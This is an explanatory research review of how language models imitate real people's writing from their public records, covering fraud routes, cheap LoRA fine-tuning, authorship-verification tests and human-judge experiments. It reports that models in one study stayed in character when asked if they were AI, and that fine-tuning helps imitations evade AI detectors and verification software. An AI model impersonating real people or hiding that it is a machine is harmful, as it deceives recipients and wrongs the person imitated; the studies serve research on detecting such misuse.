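# Using people's public writing to impersonate and manipulate them with language models

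## How a public record lets a model imitate or influence someone

Most people who use the internet have a public record, which is everything anyone can read that they have posted or published, or that others have published about them. It can include posts, reviews, comments or a blog, as well as pages where other people quote them, tag them or list them as a colleague. It shows how they write, what they care about and whom they know.

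A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Users give it a task and material to work from. If that material is someone's public record, the model can draft messages that sound like that person or that are tailored to their interests and worries. Much of this is harmless, such as drafting email in the user's own voice, but the same ability can also be used for fraud, harassment and manipulation.

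### Two routes

In text impersonation, a sender passes off writing as a particular real person's. The message goes to people who trust that person, such as a mother who reads a plea for money supposedly from her son, or a clerk who reads a payment instruction supposedly from the director. The sender needs the public writing of the person being imitated.

The other method uses the public record of the recipient, the person the message is meant to deceive or persuade. The sender chooses what to say based on what the recipient has revealed, and may use an invented name or their own. The result is a personalised message, which need not imitate anybody.

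In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) treat imitating someone and influencing them as separate categories in a taxonomy that they checked against 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. They define "Impersonation" as assuming a real person's identity and acting on their behalf, and "Targeting & Personalisation" as refining a model's output to aim tailored attacks at individuals. Impersonation depends on the recipient being wrong about who is writing, whereas a personalised message can work through its content even when the recipient knows who wrote it. Experiments that test whether a model can copy someone's style therefore don't measure whether tailored messages persuade.

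An attacker can also imitate one person to influence another. Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh (2025), in *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation*, describe a fraudster who chooses an acquaintance of the recipient to pose as, imitates that person's style, and includes details about the recipient in the message. They point out that such a fraud has two victims, the recipient and the person imitated.

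### What an imitation has to get right

People impersonated others in writing long before language models. Danielle Jones, aged 15, disappeared on 18 June 2001. Her uncle, Stuart Campbell, sent himself two text messages from her phone to divert police suspicion from himself, according to Times Higher Education's *How text messages can betray criminals* (2006). In *Text messaging forensics*, the forensic linguist Tim Grant recounts how his colleague Malcolm Coulthard showed that Danielle was unlikely to have written them. The case was the first of its type to reach the UK courts, and Campbell's conviction for murder in December 2002 rested partly on Coulthard's analysis.

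Jenny Nicholl disappeared on 30 June 2005. Messages from her phone said she was living in Scotland with a boyfriend, and one included word for her father that the car jumped out of gear and stalled. Coulthard found nine small features that separated Nicholl's texting from that of her lover, David Hodgson. For instance, Nicholl wrote "my" and "myself", while Hodgson and the sender of the disputed messages wrote "me" and "meself". Coulthard concluded only that the messages did not fit Nicholl's style but were compatible with Hodgson's, and that Hodgson was one of a group of possible authors. A jury convicted Hodgson of murder in February 2008, and an appeal against the linguistic evidence failed. In *TXT 4N6*, Grant describes a third case, from 2009, in which Christopher Birks sent messages from his wife's phone to disguise when and how she had died.

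The Nicholl messages show that an imitation combines style, personal knowledge and an occasion. Style includes spelling, vocabulary, punctuation and the way a person signs off. Personal knowledge includes details such as the state of the family car. The occasion is a believable reason to write to this recipient now, in the tone the two of them use with each other. *IMPersona* shows that matching this tone is harder than it sounds.

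*IMPersona* (2025) notes that a person's humour, sarcasm and formality shift with the conversation partner and the topic. The last element is the channel, meaning the phone number, email account, profile or voice through which the message arrives.

Hodgson had the phone and enough personal knowledge to pose as its owner. His style gave him away, but only to a specialist who had writing samples from both people. A language model makes style easy to imitate, but it doesn't help an impersonator get hold of anyone's phone.

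A fraud may not need all four parts. A message from an unknown number can explain the missing channel by opening with a story about a broken phone. A fraud can also work without imitating the person's style, at least with strangers. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo, a model now well out of date, a question from a BBC debate programme and the first paragraph of a panellist's Wikipedia biography. A representative sample of 948 Britons rated the model's answers as more authentic than the panellists' real ones. The gap was about two thirds of a standard deviation when people saw one answer at a time, and about a fifth when they saw both side by side.

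Yet the model did not match the real speakers' style. They said things like "I think" far more often, and the model used a wider vocabulary and kept repeating words from the question. Readers did not mark the model down for its style. They did care whether an answer suited its speaker, since real answers scored lower when the researchers attached them to a random public figure. The comparison somewhat favored the model because it set composed prose against transcripts of people talking under pressure on television. A friend or colleague would also have much more knowledge of the speaker to judge by.

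### Four ways the record reaches a model

Models can learn about named people through general training, because developers train them on enormous quantities of web text and some of what it contains about those people stays recoverable. Models tend to retain more about well-known people. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) tested eight models on 50 personal attributes, using the names of 100 famous people and 100 people who do not exist. Most models' answers converged much more strongly for the famous names, though small open models did worse than large ones even on these. In a further study with 303 residents of the European Union, GPT-4o reached 60% accuracy or better on 11 of the 50 attributes, including gender, hair colour and languages spoken. Much of that can be guessed from a name alone, so the figure probably overstates what the model had retained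 about these individuals.

An attacker targeting an ordinary person mostly has to supply that person's public record to the model. The simplest method, prompting with samples, is to put examples of the person's writing in the request. The model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters (the numbers that training sets). *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five samples from each of 400 everyday authors. The models imitated news articles and emails more closely than blogs and forum posts, and going from two examples to ten made little difference. An attacker can personalise messages in the same way, by putting facts about the recipient in the request for the model to use in deciding what to say.

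Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of texts, such as one person's messages, and adjusts the model's parameters so that the words the person wrote become more probable. The model can then imitate the person's writing habits without being given samples in each request. *Cheap and Effective Personalization of Foundation Language Models* (Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 100 emails were enough for convincing imitation.

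A model that imitates someone's phrasing may still lack personal facts, such as their dog's name. Software can supply these during the conversation by storing old messages or notes outside the model, searching them whenever a new message arrives, and adding the relevant entries to the request. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Nicolicioiu and colleagues combined it with fine-tuning, and *IMPersona* did the same. In *IMPersona*, the best fine-tuned model with a memory passed as the real person 44% of the time, compared with 25% for the best model that relied on prompting. Because these models differed in both fine-tuning and memory, the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from memory.

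### Why a personal model is cheap

Fine-tuning used to mean adjusting every parameter of a model and storing a full copy for each use. One copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, took up 350 gigabytes. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a low-rank method that leaves far fewer parameters to adjust and store.

Much of a language model consists of weight matrices, large grids of numbers that transform their input. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 entries. Low-rank fine-tuning freezes all of them and trains a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. For an input x, the original layer outputs Wx, and the adapted layer outputs Wx + BAx. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added. Training changes only the 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 entries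 of B and A, about 0.4% of the number in W. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the same count, using 4,096 and 8 as its example sizes.

The number 8 is the rank, which limits the correction to eight independent directions. The method assumes that adapting a trained model takes only a simple change, and results have supported this assumption. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough even in GPT-3. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the model that the developer released.

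Training takes less memory because the computer no longer has to keep running statistics for the frozen parameters. For GPT-3, this cut memory use from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The saved file for each adapted version also shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes (at rank 4, with only some of the matrices adapted). A hundred versions would therefore take about 354 gigabytes, including the shared model, instead of 35 terabytes. An operator can use one shared model to imitate any number of people by swapping in a small file for each person.

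Smaller open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, can be trained and run on ordinary equipment. Iofinova and colleagues report that training takes a few hours on a graphics card that costs about $1,200, after which a laptop can write a 200-word email in about 20 seconds. Hosted services are also cheap. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports a median cost of $81 per author for fine-tuning ChatGPT on the author's complete works and generating text.

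These results may not carry over to public records. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained on email, which is mostly private, and the novelists had published many books. If someone's public writing consists of restaurant reviews, it is in a different genre from the message a fraudster wants to send. Wang and colleagues studied one genre at a time and list transfer between genres as unexplored. Iofinova and colleagues in effect answer this objection by pointing out that criminals can also use the large amount of stolen correspondence that hackers have released, but that risk comes from data breaches rather than public writing.

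### Whether text differs from faked audio and video

Iofinova and colleagues argue that text impersonation is a separate problem from faked voices, images and video, and that researchers and lawmakers have neglected it. They cite privacy, the shortness of most messages, and how innocent the requests look.

A person can fine-tune and run an imitation model on their own machine, where no company sees the requests, and the hardware figures support this. The contrast with audio is weaker, because the same paper mentions speech models that run on consumer hardware. Whether offenders do this has to be checked against recorded cases. Marchal and colleagues found that most reported misuse relied on easily accessible tools and required minimal expertise, though their data stop in March 2024 and include only cases the media reported.

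Machine-written text is also harder to detect when it is short. An email or a post may run to only a few dozen words, which gives a detector very little evidence, even if the model hides a watermark in its choice of words. Fine-tuning makes detection harder still by moving the output away from the base model's usual patterns. Researchers can test both claims by measuring how detection falls off as texts get shorter, with and without fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found that a commercial detector flagged most of their imitations in nearly every setting, but they made those imitations by prompting rather than fine-tuning, and the texts they imitated averaged 300 words or more. The Nicholl case suggests that an analyst may be able to identify the writer of short messages when there are several of them and known samples to compare them with. However, Coulthard was asking which of two people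 wrote the messages, and Hodgson had no model to help him.

People can have legitimate reasons to ask a model for a resignation letter or a letter asking a friend for a small loan. Iofinova and colleagues tried four such requests on five models of the time, and only Claude 3.5 Haiku showed meaningful resistance. Refusal rates can be measured and can change with every release, but the underlying difficulty remains whatever the rate. The real sender and an impostor can type the same request, so a model that sees only the request has no basis for telling them apart.

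The paper also addresses the objection that people should rely on cryptographic signatures, which prove that a message came from a particular account or device. It responds that adoption has been slow, and that an acquaintance with access to the victim's devices could put a valid signature on a forged message.

A more damaging objection is that phishing and bullying already work well enough, so easy personalisation adds little. Iofinova and colleagues concede that the effect needs more research, but answer that the threat is credible enough to act on now. That may be right as policy, but their experiment was not designed to test whether a message in the right person's style deceives more recipients than a competent message without it. A different experiment could settle that question.

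## Measuring imitation with authorship software

To find out whether imitating a person's style helps a fraud succeed, researchers first need to measure how close the imitation is. The cheapest way is to use software for authorship verification, which estimates whether two texts come from the same writer. Forensic linguists already use authorship verification on disputed documents. Researchers can give a language model samples of someone's writing, have it write as that person, and use the software to compare the output with the person's own texts.

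### How verification works

Many systems first use a neural network to turn each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Developers train the network on large collections of texts by known authors, adjusting it until texts by the same author get more similar vectors than texts by different authors. LUAR, which several of the studies below use, was trained this way on millions of Reddit posts. No single number in a vector represents a feature such as commas or slang, so a vector is meaningful only when compared with another.

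The usual comparison is cosine distance. For two vectors u and v it is

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖, the length of u, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each vector has length 5, so the distance is 1 − 24/25, or 0.04.

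The next step is to decide how small a distance indicates a single author. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, did this with Amazon reviews of about 700 words. They measured 2,144 pairs of reviews by the same person and 2,144 pairs by different people, and repeated this ten times. The average distance was 0.197 for same-author pairs and 0.371 for different-author pairs. A threshold of 0.265 best separated the two groups, so any pair closer than that counts as one author's work.

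The two groups overlap, so the threshold misclassifies some pairs from each. The AUC, a common measure of how well a system separates them, is the chance that a random same-author pair lies closer together than a random different-author pair. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. The version of LUAR that Gupta and Ishihara chose scored 0.961. Its threshold can't be reused with other networks. One of the five they rejected had a best threshold of 0.121 on the same reviews.

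Performance also depends heavily on the material. In *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for networks of this kind, the same version of LUAR scores 87 on the easy verification sets and 61 on the hard ones. The amount of text matters too. In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) found that LUAR had an AUC of 0.96 on blogs when it could pool five posts but only 0.76 with a single post, which is closer to the situation of someone with one suspicious email.

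### A hundred reviewers and six models

For their main experiment, Gupta and Ishihara picked the 100 reviewers whose reviews were most alike and used six reviews from each. They split the six into two groups of three, showed each model one group at a time, and asked for a new review in a product category that the group did not cover. They used both a short prompt and a longer one with instructions on what to imitate and a ban on copying. Each model therefore wrote four texts per reviewer, for a total of 2,400 across all models.

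| Writer | Passed as the same author | Phrase overlap, short request | Phrase overlap, longer request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0% | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0% | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| The reviewers themselves | all, by selection | 0.33 | 0.33 |

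For the experiment in the last row, Gupta and Ishihara kept only reviewers whose own reviews all fell within the threshold of one another, so genuine reviews always pass. About a third of Gemini's imitations passed, and almost none from the other five models did.

A review by another customer who was not imitating anybody may have had a better chance of passing than a deliberate imitation by any model except Gemini. This is a crude estimate based on how far apart Gupta and Ishihara report the same-author and different-author groups to be, relative to their spread. If both groups are roughly bell-shaped, about one different-author pair in ten falls under the threshold.

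### Copying phrases and imitating style

The overlap columns in the table explain much of Gemini's lead. Gupta and Ishihara broke sentences into runs of three consecutive words and compared the sets of runs in two sentences, A and B, with the Jaccard score:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The score is the number of three-word runs that the two sentences share, divided by the number of different runs across both. For example, one reviewer wrote "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and the imitation replaced "fitbit" with "the developers". The original contains seven runs and the imitation eight. They share five and contain ten different runs in total, so the score is 0.5.

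For each reviewer, Gupta and Ishihara took the best-matching pair of sentences, and then averaged these top scores. A figure above 0.9 therefore means that for nearly every reviewer, Gemini's reviews contained at least one sentence, and often more, copied almost whole from the samples. It doesn't mean that Gemini copied nine tenths of its text. With the short request, Gemini reproduced 743 sentences exactly, while the reviewers repeated only 58 of their own sentences between one group of reviews and the other. The ban on copying in the longer request cut exact matches from 38 to 2 for Grok and from 13 to 1 for GPT 5.2 Pro, but Gemini still produced 690.

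Gupta and Ishihara conclude that Gemini's advantage came largely from copying sentences and not from learning anyone's style. That is the natural reading, but the counts don't show how much of the advantage would remain without the copied sentences. To find out, someone would have to remove them and measure the rest.

The other models, by contrast, reused the reviewers' phrases less than the reviewers did themselves. People's writing is recognisable partly because they repeat pet expressions, so a model that avoids every phrase in the samples leaves out some of their style.

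An impersonator can reuse someone's old sentences only if they suit the new message. A line about being happy with a purchase will fit into another product review, but it won't help with a request to change someone's bank details.

An impersonator can pick a real feature of someone's writing and still imitate it badly. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, describe the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie during a trip around the world and emailed her family and friends as her for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too, but the linguists on the case could tell that his semicolons served a different grammatical function from hers.

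### Which writers are easier to imitate

Models tended to imitate reviewers more closely when the reviewers' own writing was consistent. Gupta and Ishihara ranked reviewers by how much their own six reviews varied and by how much the imitations differed from their writing, then compared the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The correlation was 0.66 for Gemini and between 0.38 and 0.51 for four other models. For DeepSeek it was weaker and could have been due to chance.

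None of the six models was reliably better or worse at imitating reviewers with more unusual styles. A style counted as more unusual the further it was from the most similar styles in the group.

The finding about consistency may be partly an artifact of the measurement. If someone's samples are scattered, any new text will tend to lie further from them on average, whoever wrote it, and Gupta and Ishihara used the same vectors for both rankings. They avoided this problem for topic by measuring it with separate tools. All 100 reviewers also came from the consistent end of a pool of 2,144, so if the link is real, the pass rates in the table are probably higher than they would be for ordinary reviewers.

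### Why the same emails give opposite results

Results from genres other than reviews appear to contradict each other. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, which covered 400 everyday authors, Wang and colleagues report pass rates of 95 to 97% for news articles, 50 to 66% for forum posts, 17 to 21% for blogs, and about 96% for emails. But Zeng and Nini found that verification methods rejected most imitated emails. Both studies tested GPT-4o, an older model, and took their emails from the same archive, the messages of employees at the collapsed energy company Enron.

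The most likely explanation is shared subject matter. Wang and colleagues had a model summarise a real text by each author, then asked for a new text based on the summary and written in the author's style. The software compared the new text with the original, and both covered the same subject. The researchers also ran four of the models with the summary but no samples of the author's writing. News articles still passed 93 to 94% of the time and emails 85 to 86%. A model without samples of an author's writing can't be imitating their style, so most of those successes must come from content. Journalists tend to write about the same subjects, which lets software recognise them by topic.

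The samples raised the pass rate by about 11 percentage points for emails and roughly doubled it for blogs, although from a base of only 8 to 10%. On a smaller set of emails, using samples on the same topic as the new text unexpectedly lowered the pass rate from 95% to 81%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a narrow selection covers less of the author's range.

Zeng and Nini controlled for topic by having GPT-4o rewrite a single text per genre in the style of every author in that genre. Someone outside the group had written the text, so its content gave no clue to who was being imitated. The study covered emails by 76 people, text messages by 46 and tweets by 60, and used four kinds of prompt, ranging from a single sentence to a multi-stage plan. Zeng and Nini then tested the imitations with six verification methods. Three use statistics of word and character patterns, and for these the researchers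 masked the words that carry the topic. The other three, including LUAR, are neural networks.

Forensic scientists prefer a graded statement of evidence to a yes or no, so Zeng and Nini converted each method's score into a log-likelihood ratio:

log [ p(score | same author) / p(score | different authors) ]

The value is positive when the score is more likely if one author wrote the texts than if two did, and a value near zero favors neither possibility. Most values for the imitations were negative. The evidence against shared authorship was strongest for tweets and weakest for emails. One neural method, AdHominem, gave values around zero and was often inconclusive. The elaborate requests did not consistently produce better imitations than the simple one, and Gupta and Ishihara also found little difference between their two requests.

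Gupta and Ishihara report, however, that Alperin and colleagues (2025) got impersonations past verification systems in up to 78% of cases when they set out to defeat the software. In the other studies, the software rejected imitations that a chatbot had simply been asked to write, so those results are weak evidence of how it would perform against someone trying to defeat it.

Formality seems to matter even when the topic stays roughly the same. In *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, Abbas (2025) gave software the opening of a text and two continuations, one genuine and one by GPT-4o, and had it choose the one closer in style to the opening. It picked the genuine continuation every time for transcripts of speech, but only 55% of the time for academic prose, barely better than chance. Writers' own habits are harder for the software to detect in a genre with strict conventions.

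### The model's own style

In Zeng and Nini's tests, some methods were better at rejecting imitations than at rejecting real texts by other people. On the Enron emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher, in relative terms, for GPT-4o's imitations than for genuine messages from the wrong author. Since no rate can exceed 100%, LUAR must have rejected at most about 59% of those genuine messages. It was poor at telling Enron employees apart but good at rejecting the imitations, so it must have been responding to something besides the absence of the right person's style.

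Zeng and Nini compared the vocabulary of GPT-4o's texts with that of the real authors' texts. In all three genres, GPT-4o's texts had a larger share of different words, were less predictable word by word, and compressed less well, which is a sign of less repetition. Zeng and Nini suspect that the neural methods were partly detecting machine writing, although nobody had designed them to do so.

Sawant found the same thing with 1,000 texts that Qwen 3, an open-weight model, wrote as 50 different bloggers. Sawant measured similarity, so higher scores mean a closer match. Posts by the same blogger scored 0.756 and posts by different bloggers 0.626. The imitations scored between 0.484 and 0.508 against the bloggers they were meant to sound like, so they were less similar to each blogger's writing than a random other blogger's posts would be. The lowest score came from texts written without any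 information about the author. Showing the model five posts and telling it to match them raised the score by only 0.024.

The samples still had some effect. Among the machine-written texts alone, LUAR quite reliably matched those meant to imitate the same blogger, with an AUC of 0.918. Topic may again explain part of this, since all the imitations of one blogger came from the same five summaries. But the result is also consistent with the model adjusting towards each person while staying within its own style.

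Sawant's study also shows why researchers should be wary of using a language model as the judge instead of verification software. The judge listed each blogger's stylistic traits and looked for them in the texts. It found 54% of the traits in imitations written from an AI-made profile of the blogger, but only 43% in the blogger's own posts. Both the profile and the list were model-written summaries of the same person's style, so the test rewarded imitations for matching a model's description of the blogger.

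### Fine-tuned models

Every imitation so far came from prompting a model with writing samples, which leaves the model's own writing habits in place. Fine-tuning can weaken those habits. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, the commercial AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of prompted imitations of published authors and only 3% of fine-tuned ones. Detecting AI writing is a different task from verifying authorship, but if verification software rejects prompted imitations partly because they read like machine writing, fine-tuning could remove most of that protection.

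In *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) imitated 30 literary authors and had six classifiers name the most likely author of each text. This task, authorship attribution from a closed list, is more lenient than verification because a text only has to be closer to the right author than to the other 29. Guessing would be right about 3% of the time. The classifiers named the intended author for 24% of texts from a prompted GPT-4, 53% from a small fine-tuned model, and 56.5% from a model fine-tuned with the researchers' own method. The same classifiers' reported accuracies on genuine passages average about 62%, so by this measure the fine-tuned imitations were almost as recognizable as the authors' own writing.

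Copying accounts for some of the gain here as well. On BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for shared word sequences, overlap with the author's books rose from 4 for the prompted model to 40 after ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers' method reduced it to 27 without losing accuracy, so copying can't explain all of the gain. The prompted and fine-tuned texts also came from different base models, so fine-tuning wasn't the only difference between them.

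Famous novelists are a favourable case because there are whole books to train on. When Wang, Lau and colleagues repeated the test with ten bloggers, the classifiers identified the intended blogger for 22% of texts after ordinary fine-tuning and 38% with the new method, compared with 10% by guessing. The best classifiers identified the author of more than 90% of genuine posts, so the fine-tuned model was still far from matching the bloggers' styles.

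Training a model on someone's writing doesn't guarantee a likeness. In *Small Is Enough*, Chakravorty (2026) fine-tuned four small models on paragraphs from one scientist's papers to turn AI-edited prose back into the scientist's style. A classifier trained to separate the scientist's paragraphs from AI paraphrases gave the results a probability of 0.51 to 0.53 of being the scientist's, which is next to no evidence either way. Measures such as sentence length and punctuation barely shifted. The study covered only one person, and many of the papers had co-authors, so there may have been no single style to recover.

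None of these studies measured imitations by a model released in the second half of 2026. Gupta and Ishihara ran theirs in December 2025 and January 2026 and call the results a snapshot, while Wang, Lau and colleagues and Chakravorty fine-tuned even older, small open-weight models. They also did not test the case that matters most for impersonation, which is a current leading model fine-tuned on an ordinary person's posts and checked against a verification threshold.

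Verification is also a stricter test than most frauds have to pass. LUAR compared hundreds of words with genuine samples, whereas a recipient usually has a short message and a memory of how the sender writes, and is busy with other things. Gupta and Ishihara warn that even the texts from their weakest models may be plausible enough to mislead someone who isn't examining the style.

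## Experiments on whether readers are fooled

Several teams have mixed real writing with imitations and asked people, rather than software, to judge it. Their results vary widely, partly because some teams used the writer's friends as judges while others used strangers, and because only some judges knew that a machine might be writing.

### Three minutes with a friend or a copy

*IMPersona* is the largest of the tests whose judges knew the imitated person. Twelve people supplied their private message histories, and researchers at Princeton built models to imitate each of them. The 114 participants chatted by text for three minutes at a time, either with someone they knew or with a model posing as that person. Each chat began from a set topic. Some topics, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich, mainly tested style, and others, such as a favourite trip with friends, tested personal knowledge.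 The software timed the model's replies to match the imitated person's typing speed.

Participants knew the purpose of the study. After each chat they rated their partner from 1 ("definitely AI") to 7 ("definitely human"), and they learned which it was before the next chat began.

| Who was typing | Memory of past messages | Chats | Passed as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | yes | 93 | 5.4% |
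| o1, prompted | yes | 90 | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | yes | 96 | 25.0% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 500 examples | yes | 94 | 25.4% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 4,000 examples | yes | 111 | 35.1% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on all examples | no | 93 | 42.1% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on all examples | simpler version | 48 | 40.8% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on all examples | yes | 108 | 44.4% |
| The real person | | 285 | 70.5% |

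These models all date from 2024 and are now outdated. The prompted ones were leading commercial systems, which worked from a sample chat of 15 to 38 messages. The fine-tuned one was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. With enough data, it did much better than the prompted models. They had the same memory system, so memory doesn't explain the gap. Adding that system to the fully trained Llama raised the pass rate by only two points, well within the margin of error. It also raised the ratings on personal topics from 3.5 to 4.2, but the model sometimes forced remembered details into unrelated conversations.

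The amount of training data made a bigger difference. Each example was a stretch of conversation followed by the reply the person sent. With 500 examples, Llama matched the best prompted model, and it kept improving up to the full set, which averaged about 13,000 examples per person. The replies were around 20 tokens (word fragments) long, so the smallest set, with 500 replies, contained roughly 8,000 words of the person's writing. Training cost less than $5 in computing.

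### Why 44% belongs next to 71%

The real people passed in only about 71% of their chats. In the other 29%, participants took someone they knew for a machine. A perfect copy would also pass about 71% of the time, so the best model, at 44%, fell short by 26 points.

Suppose a participant had equal numbers of chats with the best model and with real people. At the rates in the table, they would accept the real person in 70.5% of chats and reject the model in 55.6%, so their overall accuracy would be

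(70.5% + 55.6%) / 2 ≈ 63%

Guessing would give 50%. Against the prompted GPT-4o, the same sum gives 83%.

Both pass rates also depend on how suspicious the participants were. Models account for 733 of the 1,018 chats in the table, and participants learned the truth after every chat, so they could work out that their partner was more likely to be a machine. In ordinary life, nearly every message from a friend's account comes from the friend. We can therefore infer little from the 71% about how often people doubt their friends, and the 44% is not the rate at which a fraud would succeed. The gap between the two figures is a better measure of how good the imitation is.

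### What gave the models away

The prompted models' writing was too polished. Claude picked up abbreviations, slang and emojis but stayed too cheerful. In a chat about excuses for skipping group events, it went on about how it regretted missing a Christmas party, and the participant marked it as AI because of "way too much enthusiasm". The fine-tuned models got closer to the right tone, but they were more likely to change the subject abruptly or contradict themselves.

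Participants sometimes let such errors pass. One fine-tuned model wrote that it had skipped an insane number of classes and then, two messages later, that it had skipped none. The participant gave it 7 out of 7. Another, which had no memory, made up a detail about an expensive camera. The participant didn't remember the person being into photography but still gave it a 6. People don't know everything about their friends, so an unfamiliar detail doesn't prove that a message is fake.

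Questions about the present moment were the most reliable check. Participants who asked where the person was, or about something as recent as the Super Bowl half-time show, consistently identified the models. Asking "Are you AI?" didn't work, because the models stayed in character. A model with web search could now look up the half-time show, but it would still have to guess where the person was.

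Participants were better at spotting the models if they often texted the imitated person or had more experience with AI. Friends and even siblings struggled if they rarely texted the person. Most participants were computer science students in their early twenties, and the researchers suspect that the general public would do worse, though they did not test this.

### People with large public records

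*IMPersona* used private messages as training data, which the people on both sides of each conversation had agreed to share, so it doesn't measure how well a model can impersonate someone from public writing. Three other studies imitated people from material that anyone can read or buy, although two of them chose people who have published far more than most.

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, a model now several generations old, on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's works. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, collecting four answers to each from the model without picking the best. Readers then tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

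In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, 25 experts on Dennett's work tried to pick his answer to each of ten questions from five options. They chose correctly 51% of the time, where the researchers had expected 80%. On two questions, they picked one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's own. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well, at 48%. Another 98 people without that background only had to spot the answer by a human philosopher, which sounds easier, but they averaged 1.20 right out of 5, when guessing would give 1. The experts' 51% shows more skill than the same score would in a two-way choice, because someone who could always rule out three of the five answers and then guessed would score 50%.

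Herbold and colleagues used much less material, a single Wikipedia paragraph for each panellist on the BBC programme *Question Time*. Their readers did not know that a machine had written some of the answers. They rated authenticity on a five-point scale, which has no chance level, so the baseline is the rating for real answers attributed to the wrong speakers. Correctly attributed answers scored 0.46 standard deviations above this baseline, and GPT-4 Turbo's answers scored 0.71 above it.

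Yet readers could not tell whether a speaker had really given an answer. When they saw the real answer and the model's side by side, they judged about half of the model's answers to differ in meaning from the real ones and a third to be similar. How closely an answer matched the real one in meaning made almost no difference to how authentic it seemed. Readers who knew the speakers well seemed to show the same pattern, but there were too few of them for a firm result. The study appeared in a journal in July 2026 but used a model from 2023.

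*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* compared models with skilled human writers at imitating famous authors. Twenty-eight writers from leading American creative writing programmes each received 20 excerpts by a famous author, a description of the author's style and an outline of what to write. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. The study covered 50 authors, and for each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works. Readers saw a genuine passage and chose which of two imitations, one by a human and one by a model, captured its style better.

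The study reports its results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If readers choose the machine's text with probability p, the ratio compares the odds of choosing the machine, p/(1 − p), with the odds of choosing the human, (1 − p)/p. This makes it a square:

OR = (p / (1 − p))²

For the expert readers, fine-tuning gave a ratio of 8.16. Its square root is about 2.86, so they preferred the machine a little under three times to one, or 74% of the time. The same conversion gives these figures for style:

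| Readers | Machine preferred, prompted | Machine preferred, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 28 trained writers | 29% | 74% |
| 516 college-educated general readers | 51% | 80% |

The trained writers never judged their own work. General readers barely agreed about the prompted texts, so their 51% reflects disagreement more than an even match. Fine-tuning improved the machine's results on style for 29 of the 30 authors. Results were no better for authors with more text to train on, but even the smallest collection was an author's complete works, so this doesn't show that a short record is enough. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a related experiment in which trained writers imitated acclaimed authors, also found that expert readers preferred human writing to prompted imitations and that fine-tuning reversed the preference.

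None of these readers had to tell an imitation from a new passage by the author. The fine-tuned model beat people who were imitating Salman Rushdie or Margaret Atwood, which is easier than passing as Rushdie or Atwood. The Dennett experiment did test whether a model could pass as the author, and the experts, despite their mistakes, picked out the real answer much more often than chance.

### Ordinary people's posts

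*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model could imitate ordinary Reddit users from their earlier comments. The researchers first trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from 2025, on real comments. In a second stage, another model compared each imitation with the person's real reply and scored how hard it was to tell which was genuine. The test used people who were not in the training set, so the finished model needed no further training to imitate somebody new, only some of their old posts and a short profile that another model had drawn from them.

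The researchers recruited 360 people, all strangers to the users, and showed them a user's history with two replies, one real and one by the model. For Reddit, the judges picked the model's reply 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. They picked it 41% of the time when it came from a version that had only been through the first stage.

The researchers ran the same test on messages that people had typed to AI assistants, and the judges picked the model's reply 57% of the time. Recognising the person can't explain a figure above 50%, because the real reply was the user's own. The judges must have had some idea of how such a message ought to sound, and the model's replies fitted it better than the real ones did. The researchers regard the human results as a check on broad trends, especially on Reddit, where judging was harder.

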